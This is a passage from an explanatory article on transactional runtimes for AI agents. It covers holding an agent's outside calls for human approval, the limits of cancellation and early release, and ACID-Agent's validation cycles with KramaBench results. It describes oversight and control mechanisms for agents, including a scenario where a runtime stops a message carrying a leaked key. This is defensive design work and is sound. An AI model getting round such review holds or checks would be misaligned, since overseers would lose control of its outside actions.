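*If Agents Were Angels* specifies how such a wait should work. The held call returns "pending" to the agent, and the outside service receives nothing. A reviewer can approve or reject the call before a deadline. If no one does, the call expires and a late approval doesn't count. The paper's prototype falls well short of this design, since it saves only part of each request and never sends an approved call.

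Model Context Protocol has an experimental feature that helps with the waiting. A tool can return a handle for a long-running job, and the agent's software uses it to keep checking until there is a result. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the handle can get lost on the way back, and that cancelling the job doesn't undo what it has already done.

Splitting the task into separate transactions gives the agent a true answer but weakens the review of the whole task. If the first transaction reads the log and the second sends the Slack message, the second review can miss the leaked key unless the derivation record carries over. Each split also adds a review, so a task with five outside calls that depend on each other would need five reviews, which is close to asking permission for every action.

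#### Early release

Releasing an effect early, as Atomix does, gives the agent the real confirmation during the run, but the effect then has to be cancelled if the task aborts. Cordon doesn't allow early release, because it commits a task only if every outside effect is still waiting to be released.

A cancellation may also come too late. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. In another, one branch of a task reserves a meeting room and a second branch sends invitations that name the room. The runtime then abandons the first branch and cancels the reservation, so the guests have invitations to a room that is no longer booked.

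In a negotiation, though, an agent may have to send some messages before the task is finished. An agent bargaining over a price can't learn the other side's answer to an offer without sending it, and a quote or a hold is no substitute. A person can approve each offer or set a price limit in advance, but can't review the whole negotiation before the agent sends its first offer.

For the outage agent, a placeholder works best for the ticket number, and splitting the task works best for the restart. A restart interrupts customers, so the runtime shouldn't release it early, and a simulated result would be worse than none. In general, it seems sensible to look for a quote or a hold first, use placeholders for values the agent only copies, and split the task where the agent must make a decision. Early release is reasonable for actions that are easy to reverse and that nobody else is likely to act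 on in the meantime.

### Checking whether the work is right

Cordon's rules cover where information may go and what the agent may change, so a message that blamed the wrong server for the outage could still satisfy all nine. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) uses transactions to catch this kind of error. Its system, ACID-Agent, analyses data files in short cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. If a cycle passes validation, its results become part of the task. If it fails, the system keeps that cycle's files and reasoning out of later work and tries again, up to twice.

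The validation combines three signals: errors when the code runs, criticism from a language model, and a measure of whether the code rests on evidence. For that measure, a small model calculates how likely the code is, token by token. If the code $y$ has $n$ tokens and $x$ is the text that comes before it, the confidence is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right).$$

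This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. ACID-Agent calculates the confidence with and without the exploration's findings, and retries if the difference is small.

Suppose the shop asks for its total refunds, and the exploration finds that refunds are marked with the letter "R" in the data. Code that looks for "R" becomes much more likely once the model has that finding, so it passes. Code that looks for the word "refunded" was a natural guess from the start, and the finding doesn't make it more likely, so ACID-Agent tries again. The measure can also trigger a retry when correct code needs no special evidence. And because the system uses the largest difference among the important pieces of code, one well-supported piece can let a guess in another pass.

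Sun and colleagues compared ACID-Agent with Claude Code on KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks, using the same underlying models:

| System and model | Score | Code steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5 | 64.0% | 9.4 | $0.08 |
| ACID-Agent, Qwen3.5 | 74.6% | 22.8 | $0.10 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 8.8 | $0.12 |
| ACID-Agent, GLM-5.2 | 77.4% | 22.5 | $0.61 |

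With Qwen3.5, the extra checking adds 10.6 points and costs two cents a task. With the stronger GLM-5.2, it adds only 3.2 points and costs five times as much, so it may be worth less as models improve.

ACID-Agent was also more consistent. Across three runs of the environmental tasks, a task's score typically varied by 18.6 points, compared with 30.9 for Claude Code. Part of the difference may come from ACID-Agent's higher average score of 88.9%, which leaves less room to vary.

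The most useful result for other runtimes comes from a version that kept failed attempts in the agent's files and memory. It scored 78.3% on the environmental tasks, compared with 90.0% for the full system. Discarding failed work therefore seems to help an agent think, as well as protecting people outside. However, ACID-Agent had its largest lead with Qwen3.5 on these tasks and no lead on the archaeology tasks, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Sun and colleagues didn't remove the confidence measure separately, so its own contribution is unknown.

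None of the tasks involved sending a message or making a payment. But the two kinds of validation would work well together, because they belong at different points in a task. The outage agent's runtime could check that the logs support the diagnosis as soon as the agent makes it, before the agent writes a note and a message based on it. The check that the message contains nothing derived from the key belongs at the end, when the message is ready to send.
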